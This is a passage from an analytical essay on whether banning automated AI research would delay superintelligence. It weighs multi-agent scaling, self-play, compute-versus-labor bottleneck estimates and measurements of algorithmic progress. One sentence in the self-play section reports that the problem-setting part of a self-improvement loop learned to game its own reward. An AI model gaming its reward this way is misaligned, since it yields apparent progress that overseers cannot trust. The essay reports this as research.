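One of the frictions that Genewein and colleagues describe, the abstraction barrier, makes a new paradigm look more necessary. Alexander Lerchner, a co-author, suggests that models trained on human writing may be unable to form concepts that humans have not already formed. Genewein and colleagues think that a modern model trained on as much text as today, but with only the science known before Newton, would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity without calculus or the idea of universal gravitation. AI systems have since proved new theorems, but Genewein and colleagues regard most of that work as exploration within concepts that people supplied. The barrier is a hypothesis, and a thought experiment can't establish it. If it is real, it would also hold back automated research, because AI researchers would share the limitation and people would have to come up with the new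 concepts with or without a ban.

### Many fast copies

If progress instead stalled at a human-level system, its owner could still run millions of copies, each much faster than a person. The copies could share memories exactly, and once one had learned a specialty, the owner could duplicate it as often as needed. An AI chief executive could talk to every employee, which would remove much of the need for layers of management. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that this would fall short of superintelligence, even if no single copy exceeded human level. The owner would need only chips, and the copies would not have to do any AI research.

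In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Ramez Naam (2026) objects that extra agents mostly add speed. They get through many problems sooner, but on harder problems the gains shrink quickly and may stop. Naam doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest questions, but admits that experimental data is limited.

Ord has tried to measure the loss, in an analysis that Clark (2026) summarises in *Import AI 475*. To perform as well as one agent, four agents needed about twice as many tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) between them. Each therefore used half as many as the single agent, so the group could finish in half the time. In general, ten times as many agents were worth three to five times as many tokens for one agent. In Jones's equation this is a λ of about 0.5 to 0.7, similar to that of a human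 team. If the rate held up to a million agents, which is a long extrapolation, they would be worth one agent thinking for roughly 700 to 16,000 times as long. But current models stop benefiting from extra thinking time fairly soon. Ord had hoped to find a lower λ, because that would make an intelligence explosion less likely.

Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a way to estimate how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence, and in some teams the number has a hard ceiling. The standard formula for averaging correlated errors shows how low a ceiling can be. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, then N agents are worth

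N / (1 + (N−1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a million agents are worth ten. This applies to agents that all answer the same question, and much less to agents that divide up the work.

How well the work divides seems to matter most. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams in 260 set-ups. The best teams did 81% better than a single agent at financial analysis, which splits into separate parts, but the worst did 70% worse at planning tasks in which each step depends on earlier ones. Teams also tended to do worse once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. However, each team as a whole had only the same computing budget as the single agent, whereas in the copies argument each new copy runs on additional chips.

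More compute does not always make a team of agents more accurate, though. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), token use rose with the square of the number of agents, yet accuracy in abstract algebra and formal logic fell by about 27% as teams of one older model, Llama 3.1, grew from one agent to eight. Better organisation can recover some of the loss. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), agents scaled better when a fixed structure limited which agents had to coordinate. Kim and colleagues found that agents working separately magnified errors about 17-fold, and that a central coordinator cut this to about fourfold.

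At least one impressive result counts against the idea that swarms help only with easy problems. In a note introducing Naam's essay, the blog's editor points out that many people credit a large swarm with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Measuring how much the swarm contributed would require giving a single agent the same number of tokens and seeing how far it got.

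Speeding up a copy differs from adding more copies, because a single copy running thirty times faster has nobody to coordinate with. It could do thirty years of thinking in a year, provided it could keep learning over such a long project, which current models do poorly. It would still have to wait for physical experiments. Many fast copies could therefore plausibly outperform large human organisations at work that is easy to divide or mostly requires thought, but it is much less clear whether they could do so at virtually everything.

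### Self-improvement without research

Genewein and colleagues divide recursive improvement into three mechanisms, by analogy with human evolution. Improvement through designs resembles genetic change, because AI produces better code, network designs or chips for its successors. Improvement through data resembles culture, because a system produces proofs, tools and worked solutions that it or its successor learns from.

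The third mechanism is division of labor. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he also had to farm or hunt for food, however many physics books there were. Similarly, AI agents that specialise may become cheaper to run, and the savings can pay for more agents, which can specialise further. This mechanism is the most speculative, because today's groups of AI agents gain mostly from working in parallel and very little from real specialisation.

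Only improvement through designs clearly requires AI to do AI research. AlphaZero, which improved through data, shows how far a system can get without it. It began with the rules of chess and random play. Its network takes a position and produces a probability for each move, p, and a prediction of the final result, v. Before each move, AlphaZero uses these to search through likely continuations, which gives it better move probabilities, π. It plays a game against itself this way and records the actual result, z. Training then adjusts the network's numbers, θ, to reduce

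(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term trains the network to predict the winner more accurately. The second trains it to choose, without searching, the moves that the search found. The third, scaled by a constant c, keeps the network's weights from growing too large. The next search then starts from better guesses and finds better moves, which the network is trained on in turn.

AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training on games against itself, which 5,000 specialised chips generated. Silver and colleagues wrote the learning algorithm, which did not change during training. AlphaZero improved itself, but no AI chose an experiment or interpreted the results. A ban on automated AI research would therefore permit this kind of training, although a ban on "recursively self-improving" models might not.

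Companies already use a looser version of this with language models. They can give a model extra compute to work on a problem, then train the next model on its best answers. Later training stages, which often use computer-generated exercises, have started to take as much compute as the original prediction training, or more. Such generated data could also ease the shortage of good human text, which could come later this decade according to one estimate cited by Genewein and colleagues.

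The weak point of self-play is judging the results. Chess has rules that decide who won, but many tasks in ordinary language have no reliable automatic check, as *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, studied a loop in which a model sets coding problems, solves them and checks the solutions. Such loops often stop improving quickly because they produce more data but nothing new to learn. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) reviews research in which one cause of this plateau was that the part of the system setting the problems had learned to game its own reward.

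These loops can also work well. *Dr. Zero* (2026) describes AI search agents that trained on questions they generated themselves, and matched or beat strong agents trained on curated examples. Liu and colleagues propose keeping a loop going by enlarging the model, giving it more time to think, and adding outside information. A ban alone would allow all three. The data loop could therefore take AI far beyond people in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check many answers, but it might do little for tasks where success is a matter of judgment.

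A ban on automated AI research would outlaw much of ordinary training if it covered learning from self-generated data, but would permit a powerful form of self-improvement if it didn't. Design work also has borderline cases, including the programs researchers have used for years to test many network designs automatically and keep the best.

### Whether the other routes would survive a ban

A ban would close one of the four routes and slow the other three without closing them, because the routes are not independent. Genewein and colleagues expect progress on each to speed up the others, and several of their answers to the frictions depend on AI doing research. If the present paradigm is not enough, AI could help find a better one. If ideas get harder to find, AI could supply more researchers, and if people can't write tests fast enough, AI could write them. The copies argument also depends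 on research, since somebody first has to build the human-level system.

A ban on automated AI research could also push effort towards other routes to superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues expect companies to search harder for new paradigms if scaling hits a ceiling, and companies barred from automating research might likewise spend more on chips and human researchers. The ban would become harder to maintain once a company was running a million copies of a human-level AI. The copies could lawfully design drugs or write software, and only the law would stop their owner from assigning some to AI research.

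Once AGI exists, these are fairly strong arguments that superintelligence is possible without the loop. There is no known reason for AI to stop at exactly the human level, and it would take several serious obstacles at once to keep both individual systems and large groups of them there. The arguments are much weaker support for superintelligence coming soon. Genewein and colleagues say that superintelligence within the next decade or two "cannot easily be dismissed", which is a weaker claim than calling it likely. They also think, with low confidence, that AI will either level off before AGI or pass fairly smoothly from AGI to a weak superintelligence. Neither outcome involves an intelligence explosion, but AI could still be helping with research in both, so this is not a forecast for a world with a ban.

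The copies argument comes closest to a timeline. Genewein and colleagues cite a rough estimate that the number of AI workers could grow 25-fold a year, which would turn a thousand into a million in a little over two years. A ban might slow this somewhat, since the growth depends partly on more efficient software. Even so, making enough copies would probably take much less time than building the first system worth copying. A ban that began before AGI could delay it by the extra time human researchers would need to build it. If the ban began after AGI, companies would already have the system, and the ban alone wouldn't stop them from buying more chips to run it on.

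## Statistical estimates of what limits AI research

A ban on automated AI research would stop companies from using AI systems as researchers but leave them their chips, so its effect depends on whether chips or researchers limit progress. If chips are the limit, most of a company's million AI researchers would be waiting for experiments to finish, and a ban would slow progress little. If research is mainly short of ideas, judgment and working hours, automation could speed it up greatly, and a ban would prevent most of that speedup. Economists have tried to estimate which limit matters more from factory data, AI companies' spending and small experiments.

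### The ceiling on research with fixed chips

Davidson and Houlden's simulation multiplied labor by compute, so more of one could always make up for a shortage of the other, though at a worsening rate. Economists have a more general formula, the production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute and L is labor, all measured so that today's level is 1. The letters α and ρ have new meanings here. α is the weight of compute, and ρ sets how easily labor can replace compute. When ρ is 0, the formula becomes the simple multiplication. When ρ is positive, adding labor can speed up research without limit.

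When ρ is negative, there is a limit to how fast research can go. As L grows, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, so with K fixed at 1 the speed-up approaches α^(1/ρ). With equal weights and ρ = −0.2, this limit is 0.5^(−5), or 32, so unlimited labor on today's chips could make research at most 32 times as fast. The table shows the speed-up for other values, again with equal weights.

| ρ | 100 times the labor | 100,000 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
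|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 316 | No ceiling |
| −0.1 | 8 | 66 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 6 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 4 | 5.5 | 6 |
| −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The ceiling also depends on α, the weight on compute. Ho and Whitfill estimated in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI that about two thirds of research spending goes to compute. If α is 2/3 instead of 1/2, the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 falls from 32 to about 8.

The formula treats labor and compute alike, so a shortage of researchers limits progress in the same way as a shortage of chips. With equal weights and ρ = −0.2, a human team of fixed size could also speed up at most 32-fold, however many chips its company bought. Critics of a ban who think that chips would limit automated research therefore can't also assume that human researchers could keep up with more chips alone, because the company would have to hire more people too.

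Epoch AI researchers skeptical of a software-only explosion used an estimate of ρ, which measures how easily one input can replace another, from American manufacturing. Their value of about −0.4 limits the speedup in AI progress to six times. Estimates for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which put the limit between about 2 and 100 times. None of these data cover workers whose abilities improved every few months, as those of AI systems might.

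### Estimates from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate using data on AI companies. They collected figures on staff, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method assumes that companies choose the cheapest mix of staff and compute. If compute gets cheaper relative to staff and a company responds by using much more compute per employee, the two must be fairly easy to substitute for each other. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures the size of this response. It equals 1/(1−ρ), so a σ above 1 means that a fixed amount of compute puts no ceiling on research output.

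In the basic version of the model, the estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labor (σ) was 2.58. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and compute per employee rose by an even larger proportion. If this estimate is right, limited compute would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

Whitfill and Wu then counted compute differently. As models grow, a company may need larger experiments to find out what works, so its progress could depend on how many experiments it can run near the size of its largest training run. That number is research compute divided by training compute. More efficient algorithms don't raise it, because they make both kinds of compute more productive by the same proportion. Training runs have grown so much that the price of one such experiment has risen faster than wages, but companies did not replace experiments with staff. This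 version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

The two versions use the same records but different units, one counting chips and the other near-frontier experiments. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates whenever λ exceeds β, as in the growth models. If σ is below 1, progress accelerates without limit only if each improvement makes the next one easier to find. If that were true, a fixed human team could also set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

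They don't choose between the two versions. The basic one has better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the equation should not have changed its estimate, which instead fell sharply. Both versions use only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. When they calculated compute prices another way as a check, the basic estimate moved to 0.89. That implies a ceiling, though a very high one (above 300 with equal weights), and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out there being no ceiling.

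The worst gap in the data is research compute, which no company published. Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, which would put research compute at nine times training compute. An error in the ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. The assumption also means the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in the data, although the second version is about that number. I therefore wouldn't give much weight to how closely that version fits.

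Even with perfect records, a study of this kind could show only how companies substituted chips for people, or people for chips, while people did the research. The data include no researchers who are better than any person at designing experiments, so the study can't show what such researchers would change.

### Reasons to expect a higher ceiling

Tom Davidson argued in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the borrowed estimates make chips look more limiting than they are. Economists usually observe the ratio of labor to capital changing about twofold, whereas automation could multiply labor by many thousands. They also tend to measure effects over about a year, but the bottleneck weakens when firms have longer to find ways to use whatever has become abundant. Davidson thinks that fast AI researchers could reorganize their work in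 days or weeks. The estimates also leave out the effect of making workers better. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that a company whose researchers all matched its best employee would progress six times as fast as one whose researchers all matched its median employee.

Davidson also disputes that the supply of experiments is fixed. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Sceptics answer that only near-frontier experiments count. But the world can run far fewer of those than it could ten years ago, because the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, yet Davidson sees no sign that software progress has slowed. This is strong evidence against a σ of zero but weaker evidence against a milder bottleneck, because companies have acquired a growing share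 of the chips, and the number of experiments a leading company can run may have fallen much less.

Davidson also argues that a ρ of −0.4 sets the limit on research speed too low. With that value, trillions of researchers of the greatest possible intelligence could make today's research only six times as fast. Davidson finds any limit below ten times implausible, since such researchers could choose better experiments, stop failing ones early, test ideas on smaller models and optimise every piece of software. This is a judgment, based partly on conversations with AI researchers, and Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic could simply accept the lower limit.

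Forethought's note estimates that ρ is between −0.2 and 0, and very tentatively gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute by 100,000 in under a year. With ρ in that range, a limited supply of chips would hardly slow the early stages. A hundred times the labor would make research at least six times as fast, and even a sixfold speedup is enough for a ban to cause a long delay.

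### A slow company and an automated one

Ryan Greenblatt's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* addresses the question with a thought experiment and uses no data. It compares three companies that each have the same total compute, equal to ten million years of work by one Nvidia H100 chip.

| | Slow company | Normal company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
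| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median of a leading AI company | Mixed, with some of the best | Equal to the world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

The automated company represents a company whose AI researchers think fifty times as fast as people. They do fifty years of thinking in a calendar year, and the chips seem fifty times slower to them.

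Most people would expect the slow company to achieve very little in its week, despite its enormous supply of chips. Greenblatt guesses that the normal company would match that progress in at most a tenth of a year. If losing that much labor slows research at least tenfold, then gaining even more labor should speed it up by a similar factor. Greenblatt's best guess is about twentyfold.

But the slowdown from losing labor need not match the speedup from gaining it. Counting only the number and speed of researchers, the slow company has 1/250 of the normal company's labor, and the automated company has 2,500 times as much. Under the substitution formula with ρ = −0.4 and equal weights, the slow company would be 57 times slower than the normal company, while the automated company would be only five times faster. Similarly, a farm with a hundredth of its water would lose most of its wheat, but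 a hundred times the water would hardly increase the harvest.

Greenblatt replies that there is no particular reason to think today's mix of people and chips is the balanced one. The compute used in AI research has grown by a factor of more than ten million since 2012, and research has adapted. By the same reasoning, aliens who thought fifty times more slowly than humans could conclude that human researchers would gain little from their speed.

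In the comments, a sceptic replied that the largest models grew along with the compute, so near-frontier experiments never became plentiful. Small models may also be too weak to learn from. Nobody could have developed reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2. Greenblatt suggested that an automated company could aim for smaller models. Training with a thousandth of the compute would set the company back by a little over four years of algorithmic progress. If algorithmic gains were as large for smaller models, a company moving twenty times as fast would recover that progress in under three months.

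The thought experiment is useful for exposing inconsistent beliefs. Anyone who thinks the slow company would be severely hampered but automation would barely help needs to explain why the returns to labor drop off sharply around the human level. However, the thought experiment doesn't show how large the speed-up would be, and its AI researchers are only as good as the best human ones.

### Whether small experiments are enough

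Much of this dispute depends on whether a company can learn what it needs from experiments far smaller than its largest training run. For this reason, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calls the evidence on compute mixed. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but nobody knows how far such extrapolation will work.

One discouraging sign is that algorithms seem to have improved faster for large models than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates, for the initial stage of training, of 2.5-fold a year at the frontier and 1.5-fold at small scale. They use a deliberately extreme equation to show why this matters. Researchers usually assume that capability depends on effective compute, A × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. In the extreme equation, it depends on min(A, T) × T, so better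 algorithms help only while A is below T. Once A passes T, the expression equals T², and even a thousandfold improvement in algorithms by automated researchers would not raise capability unless training compute also grew.

Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more hopeful explanation. Companies may have found algorithms that suit large models because they were building large models. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have reason to look for algorithms that suit small models, as university researchers already do.

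An automated company might also choose its experiments better. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this part of research taste on eight new AI research problems. The AI under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate AI wrote the code in every run. Each attempt could use one H100 for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn also had 24 human experts work under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the comparison.

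Claude Opus 5.5 matched those experts' scores using 2.3 times less compute (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). For the best models, this compute advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, regardless of compute, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration.

If taste multiplies compute in this way, a fixed stock of chips doesn't put a fixed limit on progress, because better researchers raise the effective K in the substitution formula as well as L. The wording of a ban would also matter more. A law that reserved the choice of experiments for people would let companies keep their coding agents but stop them from using AI for the judgment that gets more out of the same chips.

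But the multiplier applies to speed on one chip. Jaffe and Sherburn warn against treating a larger cluster and a longer run as interchangeable, because the first allows more experiments at once and the second allows more rounds of learning from results. They also chose problems with quick feedback and answers that are easy to check. Scores on these problems, unlike company records, can rise well above the human level, but researchers can't tell from a problem that fits on one chip whether its solution would work in a frontier training run.

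Two smaller tests point to limits other than chips. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), research agents did not write better papers when they had much faster chips. An automated reviewer's average score fell from 4.51 to 4.26, and the paper attributes the lack of improvement to the agents' poor experiment design. The test was small, and such reviewers tend to overrate papers by AI. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements quickly, but their progress flattened after a few thousand dollars per run, while human researchers kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Both tests suggest that more chips or more copies of weak researchers help little, but neither provides much evidence about strong researchers.

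### The case for experiments

Ho and Whitfill argue that economists have learned most of what they can from the existing data. They used counts of published papers to measure research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and found central values of r above 1 in all three. But the counts miss some of the effort behind each improvement, because language researchers borrow ideas from computer vision and companies borrow from universities. Software quality is even harder to track, and Ho and Whitfill had only its average growth rate for these fields.

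The same analysis also estimates r from OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. Compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff about 2.3-fold, and software efficiency about threefold. If compute gets two thirds of the weight, r is about 0.96, almost exactly at the threshold.

Like Eth and Davidson, Ho and Whitfill lower r for research on a fixed stock of chips. Giving compute two thirds of the weight divides every estimate by three, which puts them all below 1 even without assuming a hard ceiling. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* starts from the same paper-based estimates, 1.2 to 1.9, and calculates that AI progress could become ten times as fast within about 18 months if no other bottleneck appeared. The assumption about whether experiments need more chips is enough to change the forecast from an explosion to a slowdown.

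The threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated, a 15% gain in research productivity for each point of AI ability, is just as sensitive. It assumes that software efficiency and research inputs both triple every year. They also cite an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7%, below their 9% estimate of the actual gain. But research inputs may be growing faster too, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents rose a hundredfold in six months. The 9% estimate also assumes a fourfold gain overall, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high.

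Experiments could separate these effects. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each group discovers, and testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version with AI agents in place of people. Companies could also ask research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both, which would cost even less. Only companies with frontier-sized clusters could run the most informative tests. Results from today's researchers would also have to be extrapolated a long way to apply to superhuman ones.

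Two economists who worked on Cunningham and colleagues' paper also wrote a short assessment for METR (2026). They list possible shortages of data, training compute, experiments and compute for running AI researchers, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They conclude that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### How many researchers can work at once

Even with plenty of chips, a company may be unable to use all its AI researchers at the same time. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that standard growth models account for duplicated work but still imply that enough researchers could produce any amount of progress in any amount of time. But no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test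 each improvement before starting on the next.

Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI, therefore adds a limit to the model. Useful research effort depends on either the number of researchers and chips available or the number that current methods can use productively, whichever is smaller. Those methods include simulators that run tests in parallel and software that coordinates teams of agents. They can be improved, but that also takes research.

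The effect of automation depends on how quickly the other inputs to research improve. If they keep pace with the growing number of automated researchers, the standard prediction of an explosion holds. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate. Trammell thinks past data can't distinguish these outcomes because a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit.

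Some experiments also consist of steps that must happen in order, so faster chips can shorten them but more chips can't. Trammell still expects a large one-time gain when AI takes over the research, because copies of an AI are easier to coordinate than people. A ban would prevent that gain even if automation would not have led to an intelligence explosion.

Trammell suggests giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time and seeing at what size extra agents stop helping. Fixing the time separates the effect of overcrowding from the effect of ideas getting harder to find. But the test would measure how well current agents work together, and more intelligent agents might need fewer collaborators.

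### The shortage of practice

Everything so far concerns how quickly AI could improve at AI research, but superintelligence requires much more than that. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that a data center full of AI researchers couldn't produce superintelligence by itself. Models become good at what they can practice. The internet holds a vast record of programming work itself, but only descriptions of most other work and advice about it. Training a model on these is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games, since even a large amount of commentary on negotiation doesn't include the moves of a real one.

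Reed argues that learning more from each example wouldn't solve this if there are no relevant examples. Simulated practice has the same weakness as self-play, which is the difficulty of judging the results. Reed notes that on one popular programming test, human maintainers of software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept, and programming is relatively easy to judge. Some information also doesn't exist until people act. For example, nobody can know which product customers will prefer until they have had the choice. An isolated AI might therefore score very well on tests but fail in the real world, and real superintelligence would have to wait for companies to use AI across the economy.

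Forethought replied in a 2026 article on data that people who argue as Reed does confuse a trained model with the method that trained it. A network trained on chess is useless at Go, but AlphaZero's learning method produced networks that mastered each game. Human brains evolved for life on the savanna and can learn string theory. AI researchers could likewise invent a method that learns new work from as few examples as a person needs, and test it on very different digital tasks before using it to learn real jobs. A thousand people in one occupation could record about 300 years of experience in four months. Forethought expects AI to learn most work in competitive industries within about a year of an intelligence explosion, although firms might refuse to share their records.

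Data could also run short inside the data center. AI learned today's methods from millions of human-written explanations, but no such explanations exist for a method that AI has just invented. Above the human level, there are also no experts to copy. Forethought expects these problems to slow an intelligence explosion without stopping it from accelerating. If two steps would have taken four months and one month, they might instead take six months and six weeks, so the second would still be much quicker. This argument holds only if the problems lengthen every step by about the same proportion.

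The reply also assumes that the explosion gets far enough to invent the better learning method. One reader objected that research taste may depend on learning quickly from few examples, because the research frontier keeps moving. AI that learns slowly might then never start the explosion that was supposed to produce the better method. Forethought concedes that a shortage of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research. It also concedes that limited training compute could block an explosion, because r would be half as large if algorithms improved only half as fast once training runs stopped growing.

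Neither side has measured how well a learning method invented by AI carries over from digital tasks to physical and social ones, since no such method exists yet. Reed's evidence comes from models that learn slowly, and Forethought's from a few methods that people designed. A ban's effect depends on what mainly limits progress. If the limit is real-world practice, human-led companies can provide it as well as automated ones, and banning automated AI research would delay superintelligence only a little. If the limit is the lack of a better way to learn, a ban would leave people to find one without automated researchers.

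## The observed pace of progress, before and after AI joined the research

Until about 2025, people did nearly all AI research themselves, so those years are the best guide to how fast research would go under a ban. Progress was already fast. Very roughly, a dollar bought 1.5 times as much computing power each year as the year before, and companies multiplied their training spending by 2.5 a year. Together, these increased training compute 3.75-fold a year, close to the 4.1-fold growth for notable models that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues cite in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

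Better algorithms multiply the result again. Ho and Whitfill estimate that gain at about threefold a year, while *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates it at about sixfold.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Time for a thousandfold gain | Share of the growth from algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.75-fold | 5.2 years | 0% |
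| Threefold | 11-fold | 2.9 years | 45% |
| Sixfold | 22.5-fold | 2.2 years | 58% |

The shares are on a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a thousandfold gain brings a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If so, human-led research was producing such a jump every two to three years. No ban would stop algorithms from improving altogether, but even if they did stop, the next jump would take only about five years, provided spending kept growing at the old rate.

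Multiplying the factors is a shortcut for calculating growth in effective compute. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines this growth between two models more carefully, as the factor by which a team would have to scale up the older model's compute to match the newer one, using the older algorithms and about three months to adapt them. For some pairs of models there may be no such factor, because the older algorithms would not match the newer model with any amount of compute.

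### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

Nobody can observe algorithmic progress directly. Researchers estimate how much AI has improved, subtract what extra compute explains, and credit the rest to algorithms.

Ho and colleagues began by putting models of different generations on one scale. A single test can't do this, since weak models all score near zero on a hard one and strong models all score near 100% on an easy one. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, and assumed that each score depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the test's difficulty, D:

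score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and α sets how steeply the score on a given test rises with capability. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. On this scale the best models improved by 0.55 points a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

They then related capability to training compute, F:

C = k log F + b

The slope k is how much capability rises with a given proportional increase in compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k comes from comparing models that share a recipe and differ mainly in compute. Only three families, all versions of Meta's Llama, had enough data, and their average k was 0.168. With that value, b rose by 0.297 a year among the best models. A year of better algorithms therefore raised capability as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

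Because k is in the exponent, small errors in it have large effects. The first two Llama families give yearly gains of about fivefold and fourfold, but Llama 3.1 gives about twentyfold, and Ho and colleagues don't know why. The full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. Each family has four models, so the sixfold estimate depends on twelve models from one company.

Estimates also differ because researchers measure different things. Tracking the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones raises the central figure to ninefold. Companies also increased compute while improving algorithms, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument that this overlap may have inflated one well-known estimate about tenfold.

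The highest figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. In December 2025, MIRI suggested that catch-up algorithmic progress might be as fast as 60-fold a year. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match what AI can already do. At that rate, a year after a company spent $1 billion on computing for a model, a follower could match it for about $17 million. Followers have an easier job than the leader because they know the goal is reachable and can often learn from the leader's published methods or train on its model's answers. Ho and colleagues excluded models trained on a stronger model's answers, which is one reason to expect their figure to be lower.

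The 60-fold figure therefore doesn't belong in the table above. It helps in estimating how long a ban could keep other people from copying the first superintelligence, but it is of little use for estimating how soon human researchers would build that first one under a ban.

### Gains that depend on scale

The best-known long-run estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which puts the gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year. Its main model assumes that an algorithmic improvement is worth the same multiple of compute at every scale. The paper also tested versions in which better algorithms change how quickly performance rises with compute, and judged the effect negligible.

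Gundlach and colleagues reached a different conclusion by experiment. They removed improvements from a small modern language model, one at a time and several at once, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a total of 21.7-fold over the older kind of network, but the measured total was 7.9-fold because the improvements partly overlapped. They estimated from other research that the improvements they could not test added less than another tenfold. The total for small models was therefore under a hundredfold in eleven years, or at most about 1.5-fold a year.

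They then trained models of different sizes to see whether the gains grew with compute. Modern language models use a design called the transformer, which replaced an older one called the LSTM. The transformer needed about eight times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher level. Its advantage grew with scale, while most of the other improvements were worth about the same at every size they tested.

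Their results account for a 3,360-fold gain when extrapolated to the scale of 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the transformer and a later change in how companies divided compute between larger models and more data. The extrapolation is long, since their largest model had 29 million adjustable numbers and GPT-3 has 175 billion. The estimate is also smaller than the 22,000-fold gain it is meant to explain.

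If they are right, some of what looks like steady invention is due to growth in compute. Even if nobody had improved on the transformer after 2017, its lead over the LSTM would have widened each year as training runs grew. Anyone using the LSTM as the baseline would have recorded this as algorithmic progress every year, while anyone using the transformer would have recorded none.

This partly supports the critics of a ban, because companies that kept buying chips would continue to gain from designs people have already invented, while automated researchers on a fixed stock of chips would not. But it also makes the human-led record harder to extrapolate, because two big changes produced most of the measured gain and nobody can say when people would find a third.

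### Why computing power may grow more slowly

The observed pace of progress also depends on growth in spending, which Epoch AI expects to slow because larger clusters take longer to build. Its best guess, from 2025, is that every tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the time between planning a project and deploying the result.

| Main constraint | Company's investment in compute | Delay |
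|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center and its power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Nobody knows what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so Epoch AI expects investors to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, wait to see the returns, and then decide about the next. When each step takes longer, the next decision comes later. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year, which would have led to a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030. The longer delays push that date to about 2035.

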